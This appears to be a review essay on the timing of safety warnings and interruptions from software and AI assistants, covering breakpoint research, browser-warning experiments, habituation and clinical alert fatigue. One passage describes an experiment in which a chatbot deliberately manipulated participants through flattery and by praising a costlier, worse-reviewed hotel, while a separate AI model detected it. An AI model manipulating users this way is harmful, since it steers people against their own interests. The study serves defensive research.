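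Only the group with 214 interruptions slowed down, so moderate numbers may not slow people down. But in studies of other tasks, more interruptions led to worse performance. Radović and colleagues describe an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which people solved business problems more slowly and with more errors when interrupted 12 times per problem rather than four. In a hospital study, the chance of a medication error increased with each additional interruption. Radović and colleagues also cite Powers and Scerbo's finding that people resume faster when interruptions are frequent, but frequency made no significant difference to resumption in Powers's thesis.

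A company might track how quickly users return to work after each of an agent's approval requests. Based on the evidence from the five-step routine, users could return faster as the number of requests grew but work more slowly between them, so the company would need to measure both speeds.

### What waiting for a breakpoint saves

Interrupting people at breakpoints most reliably makes the interruption feel less unpleasant. People reported less annoyance in both of the office experiments and a lower workload in the trip-planning one. It is less certain that breakpoints save time. The savings ranged from more than five seconds in Powers's experiment to just over a tenth of a second in Hirsch and colleagues' experiment, and Adamczyk and Bailey detected none. There is little evidence that breakpoints prevent errors. Only Bailey and Konstan found fewer errors, and those errors did not follow the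 interruptions themselves.

The main reason to hold a safety message until a breakpoint is therefore to keep users willing to put up with the assistant. In Bailey and Konstan's tasks, waiting from the middle of a task until its end would have taken about 15 seconds, which is acceptable for most warnings but can be too long when harm is imminent.

### How software can recognise a breakpoint

In two of these experiments, a researcher watched the participant's screen and triggered each message by hand. Software has to find the moment by itself. This is easiest when the designer knows the structure of the task in advance, as with a tax form or an installation, because the program can wait until the user completes a page. Bailey and Konstan's program detected the end of a task when the participant clicked a link marked "finished". Someone drafting a contract gives no such signal and may jump from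 clause 9 to clause 2 and back. Even an agent with a written plan has a list of only its own steps, not the user's.

Another method is to measure mental load. Pupils widen when people think hard, and Hirsch and colleagues describe several studies in which Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey used pupil size to track load during a task. Load fell at the boundaries between subtasks, and fell further after more complex subtasks. Moments of lower load were also better for interruptions. These findings directly support Miyata and Norman's lull and show why a program should not treat all boundaries alike. But pupils also respond to light, and measuring them takes a suitable camera, so the method is more useful for research than for an assistant on an ordinary laptop.

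A laptop can easily record keystrokes, cursor movements and switches between windows, but these signals are ambiguous. A user who types nothing for 30 seconds may have finished a section, got stuck or gone to make coffee, or may be working out a difficult sentence.

### Estimating a state of mind

When a program can't observe what it needs to know, it can work with probabilities. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) do this with a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices. At each step, the program takes an action that earns a reward and influences the next situation, or state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the program can observe only part of the state. It assigns a probability to each possibility for the hidden part, updates these probabilities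 after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of present and future rewards.

In Steyvers and Mayer's model, the program cannot directly observe the user's engagement, which is the probability that the user will follow advice. It observes whether a situation is familiar to the user and whether the user then makes the right decision. It can give advice or stay silent, and it receives a point for each correct decision the user makes.

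Each piece of advice that the user didn't need multiplies engagement by 0.7. Engagement rises by 30% of the gap between its current value and 1 when advice prevents a mistake, or when the user makes a mistake after ignoring advice or getting none. A fully engaged user who receives three needless pieces of advice drops from 1 to 0.7, 0.49 and then 0.34. One useful piece brings engagement back up to only 0.54.

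Steyvers and Mayer simulated a user who is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Over 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time when a program timed the advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The program gave no advice in familiar situations, so the user was still listening when an unfamiliar one arose. In further simulations with the same settings, the advantage over constant advice was smaller (86.6% versus 83.6%). It disappeared when the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because advice was then worth giving every time.

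With this model, designers don't have to decide how bad annoyance is, as they do with older decision methods. The model measures the harm of a needless message by what is lost when the user ignores later advice. But the study had no human participants, and the model assumes that advice is never wrong and that users can tell whether they would have been right without it. Steyvers and Mayer also compared the program only with constant advice and no advice. A simple rule to give advice only in unfamiliar situations might have done about as well, since that is roughly what the program did.

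An AI system that gives safety warnings would also need different rewards, because the model penalizes all mistakes equally. With a large enough penalty for serious mistakes, the system would warn people even when they would probably have been right on their own.

### Unprompted help from AI assistants

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Xia and colleagues tested several of these signals with a working assistant. Eighteen computer science students wrote small Python programs with help from GPT-4. One version of the assistant responded only to requests. Two others also offered help unprompted, at moments that Pu and colleagues chose based on interruption research. One of these two used a visible cursor to show where it was working.

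The students took up 53.3% of the 398 unprompted contributions and ignored or failed to notice 34.7%. The other 12.1% were disruptive, which means that a student stopped to look, found the contribution unhelpful and dismissed or undid it. The assistant used six triggers:

| What the student did | Why this might be a good moment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted several lines of code | A step has ended | Students took up 73.1% of contributions |
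| Started a new line after a comment | The comment may be a request | Students took up 69.2%, but some had written the comment only as a note to themselves |
| Ran the program | A step has ended | Students took up 66.7% |
| Finished a block of code | A step has ended | Students ignored about half |
| Kept some code selected for 15 seconds | The student may want help with it | Some students had selected it only to focus on it |
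| Did nothing for 30 seconds | Mental load may be low | Students were often thinking hard |

Students ignored many of the messages that followed a finished block of code, even though finishing a block is a clear breakpoint. Many of these messages only acknowledged the code and asked whether the student needed more help, whereas after a failed run the assistant had an error to explain. The rates therefore reflect the content of the messages as well as their timing. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to deliver the same message at different moments. The students also used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might make more useful suggestions at the same points.

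The students took about 19 seconds to make sense of each response from the two versions that offered unprompted help, compared with 34.5 seconds for the version that waited for requests, but they did not finish their programs any sooner. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption at 1.6 for the version that waited, 4.6 for unprompted help without the visible cursor and 3.8 with it. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, so the cursor may not have made the help feel less disruptive.

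Disruption also depended on what the students were doing. Pu and colleagues counted 18 disruptions while students were writing code they had already planned and only four while they were debugging, although debugging accounted for more than a quarter of all interactions. Three students welcomed help after an error, but two feared it would make the problem harder to solve, so an assistant that offers help should probably let users choose when they want it. A warning that the code is about to delete a customer database is different from an offer of help, so we can't use the 34.7% that students ignored to estimate how many such warnings people would disregard.

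In an ordinary chat, the assistant writes only after the user has sent a message, so every reply arrives at a kind of breakpoint. A reply can still interrupt the user's thinking by changing the subject. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o for a complex valuation, and estimated their mental load from the transcripts. People who used more of the AI's content tended to produce better work, but quality was lower where the conversation was cluttered or hard to follow. The strongest predictor of a decline was the model moving the conversation to a different part of the task.

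This is a correlation, and the model may have changed the subject most often when the user was already lost. It still suggests that an assistant should answer the user's question before raising an unrelated problem. For example, if a user asks about a discount rate and the assistant notices a problem with the tax figures, it should mention the problem at the end of its answer, unless the user is about to act on those figures.

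### Does choosing the moment take a language model?

A program that looks for good moments to interrupt has to run continuously, though it may do nothing most of the time. In one demonstration, a language model reviews the user's recent activity every 15 seconds. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, replaced that language model with a much smaller model that has 1.16 million trainable parameters.

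The small model represents the user's activity as a network. Each event, such as an edit or a web search, is a point linked to the files, applications and pages involved, so two edits to the same script are connected even if they are an hour apart. The model uses this network to predict whether to offer help now and which files or pages the help should concern. It takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop, so it could run on the user's own computer, and the record of their activity would not have to leave it.

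Liu and colleagues compared the models on AUC, which measures how often a program scores a moment that calls for help above one that doesn't. The small model beat the best language model by seven percentage points. They then paired it with 14 language models, which wrote the suggestions. The average F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed opportunities, rose by 16.7 points. Better timing accounted for little of this gain, since choosing the moment added only 3.2 points when the language models had already been told which files mattered. With Qwen3-8B, one of the 14, the share of suggestions that were warranted rose from 15% to 57%, so 43% were still false alarms.

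So a language model doesn't seem necessary for choosing the moment, at least as this benchmark defines it. The benchmark counts a moment as good if the user could use some help, whether or not the user is free to receive it. The program ran on recorded activity and another AI model graded its suggestions, so Liu and colleagues could not measure whether interruptions annoyed people or how they returned to their work. A system that gives safety warnings has to judge both whether there is something worth saying and whether the person can attend to it. A small model might learn to make the second judgement too, but it would need data on how interruptions at different moments affected people.

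### Waiting for an agent

An agent creates pauses in the user's work by taking over some of it. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* reports interviews with 12 people who use agents daily and often wait from 15 seconds to several minutes for a result. They found these waits hard to plan for. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent work, but they mostly found its log hard to follow. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder. Eleven switched to other work, and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they had intended.

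A wait may be an ideal time for a question or a warning if the user stays, because they have handed over the task and have nothing to lose track of. But anyone who has turned to email has a new primary task, so the agent's software could at least check whether its own window is in front before it assumes that the user is free. The people in the interviews also disliked the idea of pop-ups during a wait and preferred help that stayed at the side of the screen until they wanted it.

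The researchers built a tool like this called Sidecar, a second chat next to the agent's that can read everything the agent is doing. It lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests other options, but nothing reaches the agent unless the user sends it. Sixteen people used agents to build a web application and make a video, with and without the tool. With it, they switched away less, felt less scattered and noticed gaps in their instructions. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about work several steps ahead were the most tiring.

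A panel of this kind could also show some safety messages. If an agent drafting a contract had to guess which liability cap to use, it could list the guess there while drafting the other clauses. A user watching the panel could correct the figure without interrupting other work. But the user might have left and not see the guess, so the agent would still have to stop and ask before sending the contract to the supplier.

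## When do people take notice of a warning?

A badly timed safety warning can interrupt people's work without preventing any harm, because people who are busy when it appears may misjudge it, dismiss it or never look at it. The best evidence for this comes from security messages in web browsers, but a few experiments published in 2026 tested messages from AI systems.

### Why busy people misjudge warnings

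*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes psychologists' two main explanations for dual-task interference. In the capacity-sharing model, people divide a limited supply of attention between two tasks, so each gets less than it would alone. In the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. Brain-imaging studies support both models, depending on the tasks and the brain region.

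Suppose the user in the contract example is holding the second half of a sentence in mind when the warning about clause 4 appears. To judge the warning, the user has to remember which liability cap the parties agreed on. If remembering the sentence and recalling the cap draw on the same limited attention, the user does both less well. If they need the same mental operation, the user can't try to recall the cap while holding the sentence in mind, and may dismiss the warning to avoid losing the sentence. Even easy tasks interfere with each other like this, and people are usually unaware of it.

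Jenkins and colleagues studied how interrupting a task affects the notice people take of the message, first in a brain scanner and then in a web browser, whereas most earlier research measured the harm to the task.

### Security warnings during a memory task

In the first experiment, 24 participants learned which browser extension permissions were safe and which were malicious, and had to pass a quiz on them before continuing. In the scanner, they saw 54 warnings, each listing the permissions an extension requested. For each one, they had about seven seconds to reject the extension if any permission was malicious or accept it otherwise.

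A third of the warnings appeared while participants were memorising a seven-digit code. They studied the code for five seconds, answered the warning, and then picked the code from a list. Another third appeared just after they had picked the code, and the rest came without a memory task.

Participants disregarded 22.9% (99 of 432) of the warnings that arrived while they were holding a code in mind, 8.8% (38 of 432) of those that arrived just afterwards, and 7.4% (32 of 432) of those that came alone. The last two rates did not differ significantly, so participants seem to have dealt with warnings almost as well just after the memory task as when they had nothing else to do.

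"Disregard" here means acting against the rules participants had learned. A participant who read the warning carefully but forgot that a permission was malicious would count as having disregarded it. The experiment therefore measured how well people judged warnings, and gives little evidence about whether they would have chosen to read them. The statistical test treated the responses as independent, although they came from only 24 people, so it overstates how certain the result is.

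The scans help explain the errors. The medial temporal lobe, which is involved in recalling facts, was less active when people answered a warning while holding a code in memory than when they only answered a warning. Participants with larger drops in activity also tended to have larger rises in disregard, and the drop accounted for about 27% of the variation in that rise. This fits the idea that the code made it harder to recall which permissions were malicious, though a correlation among 24 people is imprecise.

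### Nine moments in a web browser

For the second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers on a message that Chrome displayed when it detected signs of unwanted software. The message had one button to run a cleanup tool and another to dismiss the message. The researchers recruited 856 people online, paid them a dollar each, and told them they were helping to build an archive of videos.

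Participants watched a 30-second commercial, went to a second website, and summarised the video in at least 25 words. They then waited ten seconds while the site appeared to process the video, and received a code that they had to enter on another page to get paid. Each person saw the cleanup message once, at one of nine moments:

| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
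| Waiting for the video to be processed | 24.5% |
| Just after the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| On switching to the second website | 46.3% |
| Moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| Typing the summary | 77.9% |
| Watching the video | 79.4% |
| Copying the payment code | 87.2% |

People ignored the message significantly less at each of the first five moments than at any of the last four. They also ignored it less while waiting than between tasks. This second difference is useful to designers because someone between tasks may still be thinking about what comes next, whereas someone who has to wait can't go on with the task. Waiting for an AI assistant to answer is similar, although nobody in this experiment was using one.

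The mouse movements suggest that timing also affected how carefully people read. Those who responded while waiting or between tasks moved the cursor more slowly and less directly than those who responded mid-task, as people tend to do when they read a message instead of dismissing it.

The results don't show how many people followed the advice, because clicking "Dismiss" counted as a response. Jenkins and colleagues chose this definition after some people in a pilot test dismissed the message because they suspected that it was malware. The 78% of people who responded while waiting for a page therefore include an unknown share who clicked "Dismiss".

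The set-up may also have affected some of the mid-task figures. The message stayed on the screen until the participant answered it or the page closed, so anyone who was already closing the window had little time to notice it. The analysis adjusted for how long the message was visible, but it's hard to adjust fully for people leaving. Participants copying a code they needed to get paid also had an unusually good reason to ignore everything else.

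The experiment's message was mild and could safely wait. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog post about the experiment, *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (2016), asked whether such a vague suggestion was a security warning at all. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers, replied that the mild wording made the results more convincing, since timing alone had improved the response. But people might notice a strongly worded warning even in mid-task, and better timing would then improve the response less.

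The university's announcement, which Schneier quoted, said that haphazard timing leads "up to 90 percent" of users to disregard messages. The highest figure in the experiment was 87%, at the worst moment. Messages that appeared at random would sometimes reach people at good moments, so the overall share who ignored them would be lower. The announcement also lists file uploads among the bad times, although the wait for processing was one of the best.

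### Suggestions to programmers at work

A field study of an AI coding assistant found a similar pattern. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, followed 15 professional developers for five days. The assistant made 229 unprompted offers to improve their code. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers made at boundaries in their work, such as just after a commit (recording a finished set of changes). They dismissed 62% of the offers made mid-task, such as just after they had declined an edit by the AI.

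These offers differed in more than timing. A developer who has just declined an edit may dismiss the next offer because the last one was poor. The offers after a commit appeared as a pop-up in the corner of the screen, while the others appeared as a banner within the code. As with the unprompted help that Pu and colleagues tested, these rates can't be applied to safety warnings.

### Before, during or after a choice

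Privacy experts often recommend just-in-time notices, which appear when a person is about to do something risky. When a reader of Schneier's blog asked about this, Vance agreed that the browser results seem to conflict with this advice. However, the cleanup message was unrelated to the video or the summary. A just-in-time notice concerns what the person is doing at that moment, so reading it partly continues the same task.

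Information can affect a choice only if people see it before they choose. Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009) studied when online shoppers should see indicators of how well a shop protects their privacy. The timing significantly affected how much extra people would pay for privacy, but it mattered less for those who were willing to look at several websites. This is probably because people who compare several shops see all the indicators before buying, whenever each one appears, while people who settle on the first shop need to see its indicator early.

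A notice can also come too early. Players of a history quiz app were more likely to remember its privacy notice if it appeared while they were using the app than if it appeared in the app store. But by then they had already installed the app. People may be most likely to remember a notice that appears after they have made the decision it was meant to inform.

A correction to false news has to influence what people believe long after they read the correction. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) asked 2,683 people to rate the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Different groups saw a "true" or "false" tag before, alongside or after each headline, and another group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

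Tags shown after the headlines reduced misclassification by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown with them. Tags shown before the headlines increased misclassification by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag works like feedback on a test. People who have already made a judgement are more likely to remember the right answer, particularly if it surprises them. Those who see "false" first may ignore the headline and so forget that it was false.

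But most of the advantage of waiting seems to have come from the true headlines. Tags shown with false headlines reduced belief in them about as much as tags shown afterwards, with no significant difference. A "false" tag is more like a warning than a "true" tag is, so this experiment gives little reason to delay a warning until people have read something false.

In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) also measured the immediate effect. They invented three false political headlines and mixed them with 12 true ones. One group had to click through a warning that covered each false headline, another saw the warning underneath it, and a third saw the warning only after rating it. On a five-point scale, people who had to click through the warning rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.3 points lower than people who had not yet seen a warning. Warnings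 underneath the headline worked about as well.

Two weeks later, most of this benefit had gone. Participants accepted 1.36 of the three false headlines on average. Those warned beforehand believed them about as much as those warned afterwards, but slightly less than those who had seen the warning underneath the headline, which conflicts with the results of Brashier and colleagues. Grady and colleagues used stronger and rarer warnings, and participants had to acknowledge warnings shown before a headline, so they may have had less chance to skip the headline and forget it.

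A warning about a decision should come before the person makes it, even if they soon forget the warning. A correction meant to be remembered may work better after the person has committed to an answer. For example, an AI tutor might let a student attempt a problem before pointing out a common mistake, but an assistant should warn a user about a dangerous dose of medicine before they take it.

### Warnings in conversations with chatbots

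Experiments with chatbots offer more direct evidence. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them. It might flatter them, or praise a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. After each of the ten manipulative replies, participants had to make a choice, such as which hotel to book.

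Some participants read a briefing about manipulation tactics before they started, and half of them also had to write an example. Others got an alert when a separate AI model detected manipulation. An animated dog beside the chat barked, and a message appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a prompt to reflect. Half of this group could dismiss the message, and the rest had to write a reply before continuing.

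People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any warning, 63.0% with the alert that required a reply, and 53.7% with the dismissible alert. Only the dismissible alert differed significantly from no warning, but the two alerts did not differ significantly from each other. The briefings had no significant effect, but this does not prove that alerts are better, since each group had only about 30 people.

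The alert also came during a task, but unlike the mid-task messages in the browser, it worked. It appeared in the chat after a reply and before the user made the choice it was meant to influence, so it was both relevant and close to a breakpoint. The briefing was relevant too, but people had to remember it through 28 turns of conversation, most of which contained no manipulation.

Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, and 80% never flagged one. The alert changed people's choices without making them flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation.

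Small differences in when a warning appears may not matter if it always appears before the person decides. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a chatbot's answers to factual questions, each with an explanation. Some explanations ended with a caution that the model was unsure of its reasoning. The explanation appeared at once, after a short delay, or when the person pressed a button. The timing made no significant difference to whether people accepted the answer.

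The wording did affect how often people accepted the model's answers. They accepted 84% when the model expressed doubt, 91% when it said nothing about its certainty and 96% when it expressed confidence. All the answers appear to have been correct, and only some of the explanations contained mistakes, so the caution led people to reject correct answers. The experiment had about 23 people for each timing, so it could have missed a small effect. It also did not test a caution given after the person had decided.

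Disclosing something late can damage people's trust. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages written by AI. People who learned at the start that AI had written the messages retained 17% less of the information but kept their trust in the institution. Those who found out afterwards trusted the source much less. The experiment studied disclosure of authorship, not warnings of danger, but an assistant that waits to admit that an answer was uncertain may lose trust in a similar way. A user who has already acted on the answer may reasonably ask why the assistant didn't mention its doubts earlier.

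### Weighing delay against interruption

Delaying a warning until a better moment makes sense only if the harm is unlikely to happen before then. In the late 1990s, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed that a program should compare the expected cost of interrupting the user now with the expected cost of letting the user act on the message later. An expected cost is the sum of the costs of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

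Suppose a program estimates a 70% chance that the user is concentrating and a 30% chance that the user is pausing. An interruption would cost $2 in lost time and annoyance in the first case and 20 cents in the second, so the expected cost of interrupting is 0.7 × $2 + 0.3 × $0.20, or $1.46. These figures and the ones below are invented, but researchers can estimate such costs by asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption.

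Suppose also that there is a 2% chance each minute that the user will send the contract, and that a wrong liability cap would then cost $500 to fix. Delaying the warning for five minutes has an expected cost of about $50, so the program should interrupt at once. If the problem were an inconsistent font that cost $5 to fix after sending, the same delay would cost only about 50 cents. The program should then wait for a pause, when interrupting would cost another 20 cents, because the total of 70 cents is less than the $1.46 cost of interrupting at once.

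This method needs an estimate of when the user will be free, and that estimate may be wrong. Bounded deferral, which Horvitz and colleagues also developed, limits the damage by capping the delay. An urgent message might wait at most 30 seconds and a routine one at most an hour.

When the limit runs out, though, the program has to interrupt someone who is still busy, and the evidence from the browser suggests that person may well ignore the message. It may be better to set the limit by an event as well as by the clock. The warning about the liability cap could wait for a pause, but only until the user copies the figure into another clause or tries to send the contract.

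Enforcing a time limit is also difficult for chatbots because a language model may not be able to detect how much time has passed. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether assistants recognize when elapsed time affects the safety of a request. Widely used chat products apparently don't timestamp each user message and at most give the model the current date or time. Under those conditions, models caught the problem in only 18.6% of cases. Timestamping every message doubled the catch rate compared with giving only the current time, but models still often calculated the interval correctly without assessing whether it mattered. The software around the model should therefore run the timer, especially since a chat model normally does nothing until the user writes again.

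### How likely must the harm be?

The simplest expected-cost methods assume that people take in a message once it appears. The browser experiment suggests that many don't, which strengthens the case for waiting. The following calculation uses the response rates from that experiment, but it is only an illustration.

About 22% of people responded to the message while typing, and about 76% while waiting for the video to be processed. Assume that everyone who responds in time avoids the harm. If p is the probability that the harm happens before the wait begins, then holding the warning is better when

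(1 − p) × 0.76 > 0.22

This is true when p is below 1 − 0.22/0.76, or about 71%. For 1,000 people, the results would be:

| Chance that the harm comes first | Respond in time if the warning waits | Respond if it appears during typing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 684 | 220 |
| 50% | 380 | 220 |
| 71% | 220 | 220 |
| 80% | 152 | 220 |

In the browser experiment, the wait began soon after people finished a short summary. Few dangers are 71% likely to occur within a minute or two, so on these figures a program should nearly always delay its warning. If the best available moment were just after a video, when 56% of people responded, the threshold for warning immediately would fall to about 61%.

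The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the harm, because the formula only includes how many people respond in time. This is reasonable if the designer has to choose between two moments for the same easily ignored message. When the harm is serious, the designer should consider a different kind of message. For instance, if 90% of people responded to a screen-blocking warning while typing, that would exceed the 76% who respond during the wait, so delaying the warning would no longer help.

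The calculation also assumes that any response is the right one, although in the experiment a response could be a click on "Dismiss". It ignores the disruption an interruption causes, which is usually a reason to wait, and the chance that the user closes the laptop before a good moment comes. And it treats harm as a single event, whereas a wrong figure in a contract gets harder to correct each time the user copies it.

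A program could also show the warning at once and repeat it during the wait. With a 30% chance that the harm comes before the wait, this would reach about 635 people in 1,000, compared with 532 for showing it only during the wait. But that assumes people who ignored the first message would respond to the second as if it were new, and repeated messages tend to lose their effect. The browser experiment also gives reason for doubt, because 78% of people never answered the cleanup message, even though it may have stayed on the screen through the ten-second wait after they finished typing.

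### When a warning should block the user

A warning should block the user immediately when serious harm is likely before the next good moment to interrupt, the user's next action could cause that harm, and the harm would be difficult or impossible to undo. For example, it should block someone who is about to send a large payment to a known fraudster. Jenkins and colleagues exclude such cases from their advice to wait, and cite browser warnings about insecure connections as an example of messages that need immediate attention.

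If the software controls the risky action, it can often delay the action instead of interrupting the user immediately. An assistant that suspects a payment is fraudulent could hold the payment and ask about it after the user finishes typing an email. The warning is then no longer urgent, because the money can't leave in the meantime. This works for payments, messages and file deletions, but not if the user is about to act outside the software, for example by mixing two cleaning products.

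Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which interfaces that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. In their own experiment, they found no clear evidence that making people write a reply works better than showing a warning they can dismiss. A blocking warning should therefore probably name the danger and ask for one decision, such as whether to cancel the payment, without making the user explain that decision.

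## How fast do repeated warnings lose their effect?

The cleanup message in the browser experiment appeared once per person, but most software repeats its warnings, and people respond less each time. This effect, called habituation, can begin at the second showing. In one three-week experiment, the share of risky apps that people refused fell from 87% to 55%. Nearly all of the evidence comes from computer security and hospitals, with very little from AI systems.

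### Noticing less without deciding to

Habituation is among the simplest forms of learning, and biologists have found it in organisms from protozoa to people. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from neurobiology. When people first see a warning, the brain forms a model of it. The next time, the brain unconsciously compares the warning with this model, and a close match weakens the response. A warning that doesn't match gets fresh attention. The model also fades while the warning is absent, so the response partly recovers after a gap.

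People can also ignore a warning on purpose. They may have read it and disagreed, or learned that the danger never occurs, which researchers call the "crying wolf" effect. Habituation acts earlier, by reducing how much of the warning they take in. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a dialog box repeatedly in quick succession. Only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed.

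Someone who has stopped noticing a warning needs one that looks different or appears less often, but designers can't tell from a log of clicks whether a user has stopped noticing the warning or has read and rejected it.

### Five days in a brain scanner

*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The experiment lasted one session, so it could not measure whether this activity later recovered. Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements.

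Each day, participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. They saw each picture for three seconds and rated how severe its content was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared in four versions: with a warning symbol, with a red background, jiggling, or growing larger.

Participants fixed their eyes on an average of 9.1 points per picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline in eye fixations by about a third within a day and about a fifth over the week.

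An earlier report on the same experiment, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), concludes that habituation is an automatic response and not wilful carelessness. The scans support this, but the experiment was very different from ordinary computer use. Participants saw 260 pictures a day and had nothing else to look at. Even on the fifth day, they still looked for about two of the three seconds. Someone who recognises a familiar warning at a glance may still do the safe thing, so a fall in attention doesn't prove that behaviour gets worse.

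### Three weeks of phone warnings

To measure behaviour, Vance and colleagues set up an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Some apps requested permission to delete the student's photos, charge purchases to their credit card, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these four permissions and been told to refuse any app that requested one. They believed that the store had no connection with the researchers and that its apps might be dangerous.

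The analysis covered 102 students, who saw just under five warnings a day on average. For 55 students, the warning always had the same design, although the permissions changed. For the other 47, the design varied at random among four versions, which were replaced with four new ones every four days. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students who saw the fixed design refused 55%, and those who saw varied designs refused 76%.

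In the statistical model that Vance and colleagues fitted to the results, each warning with the fixed design reduced the odds that a student would refuse the next risky app by about 2.7%, compared with 1.2% for the varied design. The odds are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of installing. They were about twice as high when a day or more had passed since the last warning. That estimate is very imprecise, and the recovery can't have lasted, because refusals kept falling despite the nights and weekends without warnings.

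Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some of them may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the varied design kept most of its effect. Their reply shows that appearance mattered, but not how much of the 32-point fall with the fixed design came from habituation rather than from learning that the warnings didn't matter. Either could also explain the 11-point fall with the varied design.

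Designers of AI systems could vary their warnings in the same way, but this would only slow the decline, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts for months. It might also make warnings easier for a fraudster to imitate, because users can't learn to recognise a real warning that never looks the same twice.

### When ordinary notifications wear out a warning

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues paid 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a small box that reported their score. Some saw a security warning after the first picture, before any of these boxes, while others saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 boxes.

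One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score box. About 25% of people allowed the request when it came first, and about 46% did after 14 score boxes. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, the share rose from about 25% to 39%, which was only just significant. Responses to two messages that looked quite different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, did not change significantly. Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded no faster after 14 score boxes than at the start, which suggests that the effect was not simply tiredness.

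The four messages contained different requests and also looked different, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of appearance. A later article, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), draws on two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that habituation carries over from notifications to warnings, and that designers can reduce this carryover by changing how a warning looks or how people respond to it.

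Many assistants show tips, status updates and requests for feedback. If a safety warning uses the same grey box and "OK" button as these messages, the user may have learned to dismiss it before it first appears. Counting only the safety warnings would then underestimate how habituated the user is.

### Alert fatigue in clinics

For decades, hospitals have widely used software that interrupts people for safety reasons. When a clinician orders a drug, a program checks the order against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination. The clinician can change the order or override the alert. Clinicians who see too many alerts start to disregard even important ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

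*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-up alerts for hospital inpatients fired 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, an average of only about five seconds per alert.

Clinicians override most alerts in many hospitals. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. A 2024 review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, also reports that clinicians override most alerts about drug combinations.

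In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians checked overrides against patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, so the override rates don't show that clinicians are careless. For allergy alerts, the share judged appropriate was at least 63% in every study that reported it, but for drug combinations it ranged from 0% to 95%. All five studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events, so two hospitals with the same override rate could have very different safety records.

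*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-combination alerts in primary care from 2009 to 2011. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and checked eight overrides by each. Even in this group, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate.

Clinicians also override some alerts because they aren't ready to act on them yet. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared, and in 88% of these overrides the reason they chose was that they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may have picked a reason just to dismiss the alert, but if they meant it, the alert was probably correct and came too early.

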